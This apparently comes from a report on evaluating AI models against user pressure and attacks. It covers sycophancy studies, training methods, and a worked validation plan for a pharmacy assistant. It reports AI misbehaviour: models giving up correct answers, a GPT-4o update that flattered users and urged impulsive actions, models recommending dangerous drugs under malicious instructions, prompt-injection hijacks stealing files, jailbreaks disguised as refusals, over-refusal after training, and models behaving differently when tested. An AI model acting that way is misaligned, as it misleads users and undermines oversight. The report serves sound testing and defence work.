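The judges affect the size of the rates more than the order of the models. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20.0% of the flagged responses, while GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. If all five judges had to agree, the combined rates would be 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. If one vote were enough, they would be 10.39%, 4.45% and 9.91%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes suffice. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began like a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content, so a response's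 opening words are an unreliable sign of whether the model refused.

The three models also failed on different subjects. On cybersecurity requests, the combined rate was 9.2% for Opus 4.8, 0.3% for Fable 5 and 1.2% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was much weaker on subjects where a professional or literary pretext sounds plausible, such as psychological manipulation, where the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. An organisation that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would have gained protection on cybersecurity and lost it in other areas, which the combined rate for all subjects would not show.

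## Can users still push a trained model into wrong answers?

Users can still push many trained models into wrong answers, but how easily depends on the kind of pressure. In one medical study, a small model abandoned 98% of its right answers before it was trained on conversations with pushback, and 0.2% afterward. The training protected it much less against other kinds of pressure. Training a model to resist pressure can also make it reject valid corrections.

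User pressure differs from a jailbreak in that refusing usually doesn't solve the problem, and the right response depends on whether the user is correct, as in the boiling-point example. A filter doesn't help much either, because a user who sincerely believes the wrong answer has no bad intent to detect.

### Kinds of pressure

Most tests use one or more of five pressure families:

- Bare doubt, in which the user asks whether the model is sure but gives no reason. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found that this alone changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks.
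- An explicit wrong suggestion, in which the user names a different answer.
- Claimed authority, in which the user also claims a relevant profession or senior position.
- Repeated insistence over several turns. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tests this with free-form conversations instead of single questions.
- A false premise, in which the user never disputes an answer but builds the mistake into the task.

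Some studies add pressure that is harder to classify. The medical test Med-Stress, from *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), includes a plausible but false physiological argument and a warning that the wrong diagnosis is the safer choice. A false argument challenges the model differently from bare doubt, because the model has to find the flaw in it. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a finance study, puts the pressure in background information about the user, such as a record that the user, an analyst, rejects growth figures above a certain level.

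### When the user is right

Counting how often a model changes its answer can greatly overstate how often users push it into wrong ones. *SycEval* tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medical questions and reported sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. This total includes the 43.52% of cases in which the model moved to a correct answer and the 14.66% in which it moved to a wrong one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on changes from right to wrong because a change from wrong to right is not clearly an error.

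Counting only changes from right to wrong creates the opposite problem, because it rewards models that never change their answers when a user disagrees. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The user then suggests a wrong answer to each of those 70 and the correct answer to each of the other 30. The table shows how four imaginary models would do.

| Model's behaviour | Wrong suggestions rejected | Valid corrections accepted | Right answers at the end |
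|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Always agrees | 0% | 100% | 30 |
| Agrees half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Usually tells the two apart | 90% | 80% | 87 |

The first model has a perfect score against wrong suggestions and a score of zero on valid corrections. Only the fourth shows any correction selectivity, since it can tell good corrections from bad ones. A simple way to measure it is

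$$\text{selectivity}=a-w$$

where $a$ is the share of valid corrections the model accepts and $w$ is the share of wrong suggestions it accepts. The first three models all score 0, the fourth scores 0.7, and a perfect model would score 1.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures both sides with 600 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. It challenges a model's answers with doubt, appeals to authority and explicit wrong suggestions, each in three fixed wordings. Seven widely used assistants differed substantially, and a model's willingness to change its answer did not by itself make it selective about when to change it. The 600 questions come from only 272 distinct question stems, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent would be too narrow.

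There is also a question of how much weight a model should give to a user's unsupported claim. Let $p_m$ be the probability that the model's own answer is right and $p_u$ the probability that the user's is, both before the user speaks. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the user's answer over the model's then become

$$\frac{p_u}{p_m}\cdot\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ says how many times likelier the user is to give that answer if it is right than if the model's answer is. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the user's 2% should keep its answer, since the odds are only about 0.1. But with 50% and 30% the odds are 3, and it would be reasonable to switch.

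A test in which the user is always wrong counts both switches as failures. In the second case, the best reply may be for the model to say it is unsure and ask for a source, but a multiple-choice test can't reward that reply. Some of the switching that researchers measure on hard questions may therefore be sensible with real users, who are usually better informed than the simulated ones.

### How easily do recent models give in?

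How often models give in depends heavily on how hard the question is. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice science questions, then suggested a wrong option whenever the model had answered correctly. They used school-level questions (ARC-Challenge) and much harder graduate-level ones (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the share of right answers each model gave up for the user's wrong one. Developers have since replaced all these models.

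| Model | School-level questions | Graduate-level questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 58.5% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4% | 12.7% |

GPT-4.1 initially answered only 41% of the graduate-level questions correctly, so its tendency to change its answers when challenged is understandable. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even more often, which is harder to justify because it initially answered 88% correctly.

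Models that reason before answering usually resist pressure better. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than DeepSeek-V3 in this test, and Xiao and colleagues found the same comparing R1 with the later V3.2. The effect of size is less clear. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* reports that larger models in the same family were up to 81.4% less sycophantic. But on the school-level questions, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave up 62% of its right answers, while the 32-billion version gave up only 15%.

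The same model can resist one kind of pressure and give in to another. Xiao and colleagues put GPT-4o through three turns of escalating pressure on medical questions that it and two other leading models had all answered correctly. By the third turn, GPT-4o had abandoned 16% of its correct answers under repeated doubt, 58% under warnings about safety, 63% under false physiological arguments and 96% when the user posed as the hospital's chief of medicine.

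Newer models seem to have improved against simple claims of authority. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni put false authority claims to 22 models, using 1,302 questions, and found that GPT-5 followed the false answer 4% of the time and GPT-4 80% of the time. However, GPT-5 did very badly in another test, by An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*

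An and colleagues combined four manipulative styles: demanding obedience, insulting the model, making future approval depend on compliance, and "reality denial", which tells the model to treat the user's version of the facts as correct. They turned each style on or off and used two different system prompts, one that put truth first and one that put pleasing the user first. This gave $2\times2^4=32$ versions of each prompt, which they tried on six models using about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. A regression then separated the effects:

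$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})}=\beta_0+\beta_S S+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_k D_k+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\beta_{Sk}\,S\,D_k$$

$S$ stands for the system prompt and $D_k$ for the $k$th style. Each is $+1$ or $-1$, so turning a style on changes the left-hand side by $2\beta_k$, averaged over the two system prompts. For reality denial on GPT-5, $\beta_k$ is about −1.80, which divides the odds of a right answer by about 36. If accuracy were 90% without reality denial, it would be about 20% with it. Insults had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 90% to 87%. Reality denial also clearly reduced accuracy on the three open Qwen3 models, but not on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

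All six models were also less accurate when the system prompt included an instruction to please the user. The company running an application can control this prompt.

GPT-5's result probably overstates its sycophancy. Reality denial instructs the model to leave out contrary facts and answer as if the user were right, so a model may be following an instruction it considers legitimate. An and colleagues also counted any reply without a valid option as wrong, which would include a refusal to follow that instruction.

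Background information about a user can push a model into wrong answers even when the user doesn't argue with it. Zhao and colleagues tested eight recent models on questions about companies' financial reports. GPT-5.2 answered 87% correctly without pressure, 91% when the user rejected its answer and asked it to try again, and 87% when the user also proposed a wrong answer. But its accuracy fell to 49% when the prompt included background on the user that pointed to a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83% to 71% under either kind of pushback and to 24% with the background information. Neutral background information made little difference, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the drop.

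Some of these failures are debatable, though. In one example, the background says that the user's team calculates a ratio with its own simplified formula. A model that uses that formula doesn't match the reference answer but may be giving the team what it wants. The ideal reply would state which formula it used, but the models' replies seldom mentioned the influence of such information. GPT-5.2's replies did so in 26% of cases.

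*Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites work by Dubois and colleagues showing that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. A test that uses only one form may therefore give a poor estimate of sycophancy for users who prefer the other.

### What training against pressure achieves

Training can work very well when the test repeats the mistake the model was trained to avoid, even on new subjects. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a letter telling people to avoid a brand-name drug because of new side effects and take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so the letter would be false. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly when asked, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs tested.

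The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 such requests, each paired with a reply that rejects the request and usually explains why. They then tested the models on cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's rose from 30% to 99%. Results were similar when the two names belonged to the same singer, writer or place.

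This is strong evidence that the training transfers to new topics, but not that it transfers to new kinds of pressure, because every test request treated two names for the same thing as if they were different things. The models also gave the correct reason in only 79% and 70% of the cancer-drug cases. Without a correct explanation, a patient who gets a refusal may still believe that the drugs are different.

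The trained GPT-4o mini complied with 15 of 20 legitimate requests, such as letters about real drug recalls, and the trained Llama with only 12. These results suggest that the training led to over-refusal, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it did not. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for GPT-4o mini's refusal rate runs from about 11% to 47%. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

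Zhang and colleagues propose Pressure-Tune, a method that trains models to defend a correct answer when a user disputes it. They created 11,190 conversations from ARC-Challenge training questions. In each, the model answers correctly, the user objects and proposes a wrong option, and the model explains why its first answer was right. A stronger model, given the correct answer, wrote the explanations. The next table shows results on ARC-Challenge's test questions before and after training.

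| Model | Right answers abandoned after an objection | Accuracy with no pressure | Accuracy when the question includes a wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% → 12.0% | 80.3% → 76.8% | 4.9% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.3% → 41.7% | 89.8% → 89.6% | 53.5% → 58.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1% → 1.0% | 85.2% → 85.2% | 68.7% → 73.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93.2% → 62.0% | 76.0% → 76.2% | 22.5% → 29.9% |

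The objections in the first column closely resemble those in training. In the last column, the user states the wrong answer together with the question, for instance by claiming to be a geographer and naming an option. Training helped much less against these claims on three of the four models, which a developer who tested only objections would have missed. After training, objections had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, but a wrong claim in the question still lowered its accuracy by 12 points, compared with 16 before training.

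Zhang and colleagues say that Pressure-Tune preserves a model's responsiveness to valid feedback, but their pressure test can't confirm this because, when a model's first answer was wrong, the simulated user always suggested another wrong answer. The user is also mistaken in every training conversation, so Llama could be giving in less often partly because it learned to disagree with users in general.

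Xiao and colleagues' resilience-oriented fine-tuning (R-FT) gives the most complete protection. They had DeepSeek-R1 respond to the kinds of pressure used in Med-Stress on medical questions outside the test set, kept the responses that held to the right diagnosis with sound reasoning, and trained two small models on them. Training cut the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned after three turns of pressure from 98.45% to 0.16%, and the share that Qwen3-4B abandoned from 19.59% to 0.08%. A system prompt telling the model to put evidence before deference lowered Llama's rate only to 92%.

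The examples of resisting pressure probably accounted for most of the improvement. In a control experiment, the researchers trained Llama only on DeepSeek-R1's first answers, without the pressure that followed. Llama still abandoned about 94% of its correct answers, so good medical reasoning alone was evidently not enough to make it defend them.

The medical test used new questions but the same types of pressure as the training. Xiao and colleagues also tried R-FT on FARM, a set of conversations that use persuasive misinformation on general topics. R-FT reduced the share of right answers abandoned from 50–75% to 14–37% across FARM's four groups of questions. That is a large improvement in a new domain, but the failure rate is still far higher than the 0.16% in the medical test.

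Zhao and colleagues' attempt to train a model to resist pressure in finance mostly failed. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on 1,000 financial examples, half of which contained misleading information about the user's preferences. On new questions with the same type of pressure, accuracy was 36% before training and 38% after, compared with 79% for the original model without pressure. When the misleading information came through a tool instead, accuracy went from 32% to 31%. The researchers note that results for these models varied more than usual, so the two-point gain may be noise.

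It isn't clear why this training had so much less effect than the other methods. It used fewer than a tenth as many examples as Pressure-Tune and went through them only once. The task may also be harder to learn, since an agent should use most of what it knows about a user's preferences and ignore only what would distort a factual answer.

### Training can make a model stubborn

Several methods try to teach models both to resist misinformation and to accept good corrections. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) introduces one, DuET-PD, which simulates three-turn conversations in which the user argues for either a wrong answer or the right one. One of its two training sets rewards only resistance to misinformation. The other, called holistic, also rewards accepting good corrections. Both use direct preference optimisation, with an ideal reply as the preferred response and the model's original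 reply as the rejected one.

Xiao and colleagues compared DuET-PD with R-FT and PBT, another method meant to balance resisting and accepting persuasion. They pressed Llama-3.1-8B, without offering evidence, to abandon its right answers, and gave it valid clinical evidence when it was wrong. The selectivity column is calculated from the other two.

| Training method | Right answers kept under pressure | Valid corrections accepted | Selectivity |
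|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% | 0.1 |
| PBT | 61.4% | 78.4% | 0.4 |
| R-FT | 99.8% | 59.7% | 0.6 |

R-FT is the most selective of the three, but it ignored valid evidence about 40% of the time, which in medicine could be as dangerous as giving in to pressure. DuET-PD's result shows that a method designed to teach a model both to resist wrong claims and to accept valid evidence can still produce one that agrees with almost anyone when the pressure is unfamiliar. R-FT had an advantage because it had trained on the same kinds of medical pressure.

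Xiao and colleagues combine both skills into an overall score, which is 90% for R-FT, 68% for PBT and 36% for DuET-PD. This score favours models that rarely change their answers. If it counts all 800 questions equally, which seems likely from the figures, a model that gave R-FT's first answers and never changed them would score about 77%, higher than both PBT and DuET-PD. The comparison also has no correction rate for the untrained model, so readers can't tell from it how much of R-FT's reluctance to change its answers came from the training.

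*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models resist pressure and how well they accept evidence, before and after training. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the next message contained a reference note supporting the correct answer. The researchers trained four small open models with direct preference optimisation, either only on examples of resisting pressure or also on examples of accepting evidence.

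The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out questions, in percentage points. "Yielding" is the share of right answers the model abandons under pressure, which should fall, and "updating" is the share of wrong answers it corrects after the note, which should rise.

| Type of question | Yielding, pressure examples only | Updating, pressure examples only | Yielding, both kinds | Updating, both kinds |
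|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training on pressure alone did the most damage in fact-checking. On a separate set of fact-checking questions, the untrained model had abandoned right answers under pressure 91% of the time and accepted valid corrections 80% of the time. If the held-out questions were similar, the trained model still abandoned more than half of its right answers and accepted only about a quarter of valid corrections.

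Training a model to resist pressure doesn't always make it worse at accepting valid corrections. On lesser-known facts, this training improved both skills, and adding examples of valid corrections improved both on three of Llama's four question sets. Across all four models, the mixed training improved both skills in 9 of 16 cases. Three of the seven failures were on Qwen3-8B, which had yielded only 17% of the time before training. Training that model only to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. A developer should therefore measure how often a model gives in before training it to resist.

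The consistency training that Shah and colleagues used against jailbreaks and injections could run into the same difficulty. It teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the clean one. Applied to user pressure, it would teach the model to answer as if the user had not objected, so the model would keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Whoever builds the training pairs would have to separate objections that only apply pressure from those that offer useful information.

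Ma and colleagues suggest that the two skills are hard to separate because they use much of the same machinery inside the model. They measured how each kind of message shifts the model's activations $h$, on average:

$$v_{\mathrm{yield}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(\text{pressure})-h(\text{no message})\bigr],\qquad v_{\mathrm{update}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(\text{evidence})-h(\text{no message})\bigr]$$

The two shifts pointed in similar directions on every model and question set, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding were also among the 50 that mattered most for updating, depending on the model.

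Both shifts, however, are measured from a state with no second message, so part of their similarity could come from the model's reaction to receiving any follow-up. A neutral follow-up would have been a better baseline. When the researchers removed the shared component and adjusted the activations directly, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. This suggests that updating can be partly separated from yielding, but the method is far from a dependable fix.

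Before any training, all four models corrected their mistakes less often when the user presented the note's content as a personal opinion instead of a reference. Qwen3-8B's average correction rate was 53.7% when the content was presented as a reference and 40.0% when it was presented as an opinion. Some caution about a user's opinion is reasonable, but in these tests the content was equally good in both forms.

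The notes in Ma and colleagues' test always supported the correct answer, so a model that followed every reference note would get a perfect updating score. Real users also paste in outdated guidelines, sources they have misread and invented quotations. A model that has learned to resist unsupported insistence but accept anything that looks like a source would do well on both halves of this test and still be easy to mislead.

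## How should a system be validated when its users may mislead it?

A developer should decide in advance which wrong outputs matter and how many it will accept. It should also keep some attack families out of training, then test the complete system on every family. Each family needs its own pass mark, because a system can do well on average and still fail badly on one family. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to release an assistant that answers customers' questions about their medicines. The chain and its figures are invented, but a real developer could use the same steps and arithmetic.

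### What could go wrong, and who could cause it

The chain starts by classifying wrong answers by the harm they could do. It calls an answer dangerous if a customer who followed it could need hospital treatment. For example, people who take methotrexate for arthritis normally take it once a week, and taking it every day can be fatal. Agreeing to a daily dose would therefore be a dangerous error, while getting the colour of the tablet wrong would be a minor one. The chain counts the two separately because a fall in minor errors could otherwise hide a rise in dangerous ones.

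The next step is to list who might mislead the assistant, because different people call for different tests. Most will be sincere customers who misremember a dose, confuse two drug names or rely on an old leaflet. A few will push repeatedly for advice they know is unsafe. An outsider could also plant instructions in a web page that the assistant reads.

Someone who controls the assistant's instructions could do far more damage. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o malicious instructions along with real patient notes. It recommended dangerous drug combinations in 61% of cases, compared with 1% under normal instructions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and customers can't normally edit an assistant's instructions. The chain should address this risk mainly by restricting who can edit those instructions.

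Test cases should resemble what the system's users would really write, but they often don't. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested medical language models with misleading, hostile or altered input. Eleven studies used situations that could plausibly arise in clinical work, three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and 19 used implausible ones. In 15 of those 19, the tester was trying to deceive the model, for instance by asking it to explain why a wrong answer was correct. Others used inputs that no clinician would write, such as notes with the key medical terms masked out.

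Clinicians' involvement was also limited. Nineteen of the 33 studies involved experts from the relevant field, but in ten of those studies the experts helped only with the design and did not assess the model's answers. Only eight of the 19 studies used plausible situations throughout.

In these counts, a question is plausible only if a practising clinician could ask it in routine work, but patients ask different questions. Chang and colleagues class the study of false letters about brand-name drugs, described earlier, as intentional misrepresentation, but a customer who doesn't know that two names refer to the same drug could sincerely ask for something similar. Deliberately deceptive tests can reveal the worst a system can do, though they can't show how often ordinary customers will get bad advice. The chain therefore bases its test cases on questions from its own shops, and pharmacists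 check that each one is realistic and has a clear correct answer.

### Keeping some families out of training

The chain sorts misleading messages into five families. It trains the assistant on three: doubt without a reason, misremembered facts, and claims that a doctor has approved something. It keeps the other two, repeated insistence and outdated or misread sources, for testing only. These tests partly show how the assistant will handle mistakes it wasn't trained on, though two families can't represent all such mistakes.

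Nobody who works on the assistant should see the held-out cases, because even knowing the test families made one of Khan and P's filters look better than it was. The chain therefore pays an outside team to write and keep these cases.

Before that team opens them, the chain freezes the model, its instructions, the filters and the human review procedure. If the developers could see the failures, adjust a filter and run the same cases again, the new score would partly reflect how well the filter fitted those cases. A family used this way is no longer held out, so the next version needs a different one.

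### Testing the system that customers will use

The main test consists of static cases, which are easy to run in large numbers and to repeat. Well-chosen static cases can represent sincere customers fairly well, because those customers don't tailor their mistakes to fool the assistant. Deliberate attackers adapt, so the chain also hires testers to seek dangerous advice on 150 drug questions. The testers get up to 20 conversations per question and can change their approach after every reply. The chain records this conversation limit with the result.

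Testing a system only with existing attacks can greatly understate how vulnerable it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The best existing prompt injection hijacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model on some of the benchmark's office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks, which the testers had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, banking and messaging settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the result from existing attacks would have been just as misleading for a newer model with a similar weakness.

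Each misleading case needs a counterpart in which the customer is right, so that the chain can measure correction selectivity. In one case, the assistant correctly says that a customer should take methotrexate weekly, and the customer insists on a daily dose. In its counterpart, the tester writes a daily dose into the assistant's first reply, and the customer correctly objects. A model may treat an error that someone else wrote into its reply differently from one it made itself, so the chain also includes some real errors from earlier trials. It also tests ordinary questions without any pressure, to check for over-refusal.

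All these tests use the complete system. The chain's assistant has a filter that compares doses with an official table and sends suspicious answers to a pharmacist for review. Testing the model alone would miss the effect of these safeguards, as well as errors caused by the surrounding software, such as a search that returns an old leaflet.

Testing the parts separately and multiplying the results can also give the wrong rate. Suppose the model gives dangerous answers in 5% of misleading conversations and reviewers miss 10% of dangerous answers. If the errors are independent, customers receive a dangerous answer in 0.5% of these conversations. But a misleading leaflet that convinces the model may also convince a busy pharmacist. If reviewers miss half of the dangerous answers in these conversations, the rate is 2.5%. NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the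 failures of automated detectors may similarly be correlated with those of the model they monitor. The chain therefore mixes test cases into the pharmacists' normal work. It leaves them unmarked because reviewers who know they are being tested may be unusually careful.

### Setting pass marks and the size of the test

The chain writes down its pass marks before the tests, so that nobody can choose a standard that the results happen to meet:

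- For each static family, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers must be no more than 1%.
- For the adaptive test, the upper bound on the share of drug questions that testers break must be no more than 5%.
- In every family, the assistant must accept at least 90% of valid corrections.
- It must give a useful answer to at least 95% of ordinary questions.

The upper bound allows for luck in the choice of test cases. If $k$ of $n$ independent cases fail, it is the failure rate $p$ at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time:

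$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

By the rule of three described earlier, 300 cases per family are enough to meet the 1% mark if none of them fails. But such a small test would often reject a good system. If the true failure rate were 0.1% in every family, the assistant would pass all five tests only about 22% of the time. With 1,000 cases per family, the chain can allow up to four failures in each, and the same assistant would pass all five about 98% of the time. The chain therefore uses 1,000 cases per family, covering a wide range of drugs and situations.

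Statistics can't determine whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable, because that is a judgement about harm. Based on a small trial, the chain expects customers to mislead the assistant in about 2,000 conversations a month, so a 1% rate would mean about 20 dangerous answers. The chain accepts this only because the label on each medicine also states the correct dose. If it could tolerate no more than two dangerous answers a month, it would need to lower the limit to 0.1% and test at least 3,000 cases per family without a failure.

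### A good average and one bad family

The table below shows invented results for the static test. The last column is the measured rate times the expected number of misleading conversations of each kind, with the figure for the upper bound in brackets.

| Attack family | Used in training? | Dangerous answers in 1,000 cases | Upper bound | Conversations a month | Expected dangerous answers a month |
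|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt without a reason | Yes | 0 | 0.30% | 500 | 0 (1.5) |
| Misremembered facts | Yes | 2 | 0.63% | 600 | 1.2 (3.8) |
| Claims that a doctor approved | Yes | 1 | 0.47% | 400 | 0.4 (1.9) |
| Repeated insistence | No | 3 | 0.77% | 200 | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Outdated or misread sources | No | 30 | 4.0% | 300 | 9.0 (12.1) |

Over all 5,000 cases, 36 answers were dangerous, a rate of 0.72% with an upper bound of 0.95%. A developer with a single pass mark of 1% for the average would have released the assistant. Weighting the families by how often customers use them lowers the average to 0.56%, because most misleading conversations belong to families that the assistant handles well. Yet misread or outdated sources account for nine of the 11.2 dangerous answers expected each month. The assistant sometimes accepts a false claim when a customer cites a source such as a leaflet,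 although it has learned to resist customers who merely insist.

The assistant met the other thresholds. In the adaptive test, testers got dangerous advice on two of the 150 drug questions, which gives an upper bound of 4.1% on the rate of dangerous advice. The assistant accepted 91% to 96% of valid corrections, depending on the family, and answered 97% of ordinary questions usefully. It still fails because the chain required every family to pass.

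Training the assistant to distrust leaflets might fix the problem, but it could also make the assistant reject correct ones. Several experiments found this loss of correction selectivity. The chain instead decides to send any conversation in which a customer cites a source to a pharmacist. Suppose the system recognises 90% of these conversations, and pharmacists catch every dangerous answer in them. The expected number of dangerous answers from this family then falls from 9 a month to 0.9. If another 900 customers a month cite sources correctly, pharmacists will have to review about 1,080 extra conversations a month, or 36 a day.

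This change makes the assistant a new system, so the chain has to test it again with new cases. If the estimates are right, the failure rate for sources will be 0.3%, and the assistant will pass that family about 82% of the time. The chain doesn't release it until it has passed.

Averages from real tests also hide large differences between tasks. CAISI measured how often five kinds of injected task succeeded, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program or stealing a user's files. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt but only 80% within 25, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The tasks also differed in how much harm they would do. Running a malicious program was easy and very harmful, so it deserved more attention than the average alone would justify. Stealing files rarely worked but would do great damage when it did.

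### After release

The chain repeats the tests at every release, even one that changes only a filter or the assistant's instructions. It also asks the supplier of the underlying model not to replace it without notice. The chain keeps cases from families it has already opened as a permanent check for old problems coming back. Each major release needs a new held-out family. Even if the outside team reveals only whether the assistant passed, developers who keep trying versions until one passes will gradually fit the system to the hidden cases. The team should therefore limit how often it runs them and keep others in reserve.

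Testing a system before release can't replace monitoring it in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Users may also mislead the system in ways that testers didn't anticipate.

Complaints are a poor way to find these failures, because a customer who has talked the assistant into a wrong answer is likely to be satisfied with it. Random checks also find few of them. If the chain handles 40,000 conversations a month and 11 contain a dangerous answer, a random sample of 1,000 will contain an average of 0.3 of them. Pharmacists should therefore read a small random sample and a much larger share of the conversations in which the assistant changed its answer after a customer objected.

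When the pharmacists find a failure, the developers can train on it and add it to the permanent check, but they should not ask the outside team for similar cases from the held-out set. If the failure belongs to a held-out family, training on it means the family is no longer held out, and the outside team has to replace it. Delaying the repair to preserve the test would be a mistake, because customers are already at risk.

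### An update that users liked

A system can do well in its tests and still be unfit for release, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a good reason to test the combination even after testing each change separately.

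Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI launched the update because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

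OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring therefore caught the problem fairly quickly, but according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure was considerable.

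OpenAI used user approval as evidence of quality, but sycophantic models are good at winning approval. The pharmacy chain would make the same mistake if it treated customer satisfaction as evidence of correct advice. Requiring GPT-4o to pass a sycophancy test might have stopped the release, but only if the test covered the right behaviour. A test of whether the model abandoned correct answers to quiz questions could easily have missed its tendency to encourage users' anger.

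OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates earlier. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. This last promise matters most, because without it OpenAI would face the same choice between good trial results and a warning from a test.

### Should the tests stay the same?

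Fixed tests are useful for comparing systems. If two systems face the same cases, a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the systems than from the choice of cases, and anyone can repeat the comparison. NIST complains that papers on defences routinely report results that nobody can compare, because their assumptions and methods differ. A fixed test also shows whether an update has brought back an old failure.

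But fixed tests become less informative over time. Developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and models eventually score too well for the tests to reveal much, as happened with OpenAI's older prompt injection tests. Meanwhile, attackers look for whatever the tests have missed. NIST says that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, and that defences often appear very powerful until someone tests them against unforeseen attacks.

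Changing the attacks makes the score depend on the attacker's skill, which is why Fable 5.1's weaker results were hard to interpret. Running the new attack on the previous version as well makes the two versions comparable. For example, if a new attacker breaks the previous version on 12% of items and the current version on 6%, the current version is more resistant, even if an older attacker broke the previous version on only 4%.

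Large competitions can combine realistic attacks with a fair comparison of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure. This comparison would help a buyer choose between the models even though none was fully secure.

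Attacks that worked on the more resistant models in the competition often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A fixed test built from attacks on weak or outdated models is therefore likely to be too easy. Developers should build tests from attacks that beat the most resistant models available, and update them from time to time.

I think the pharmacy chain needs both fixed cases to compare releases and adaptive attacks to look for new weaknesses. It should report the two results separately.

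### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

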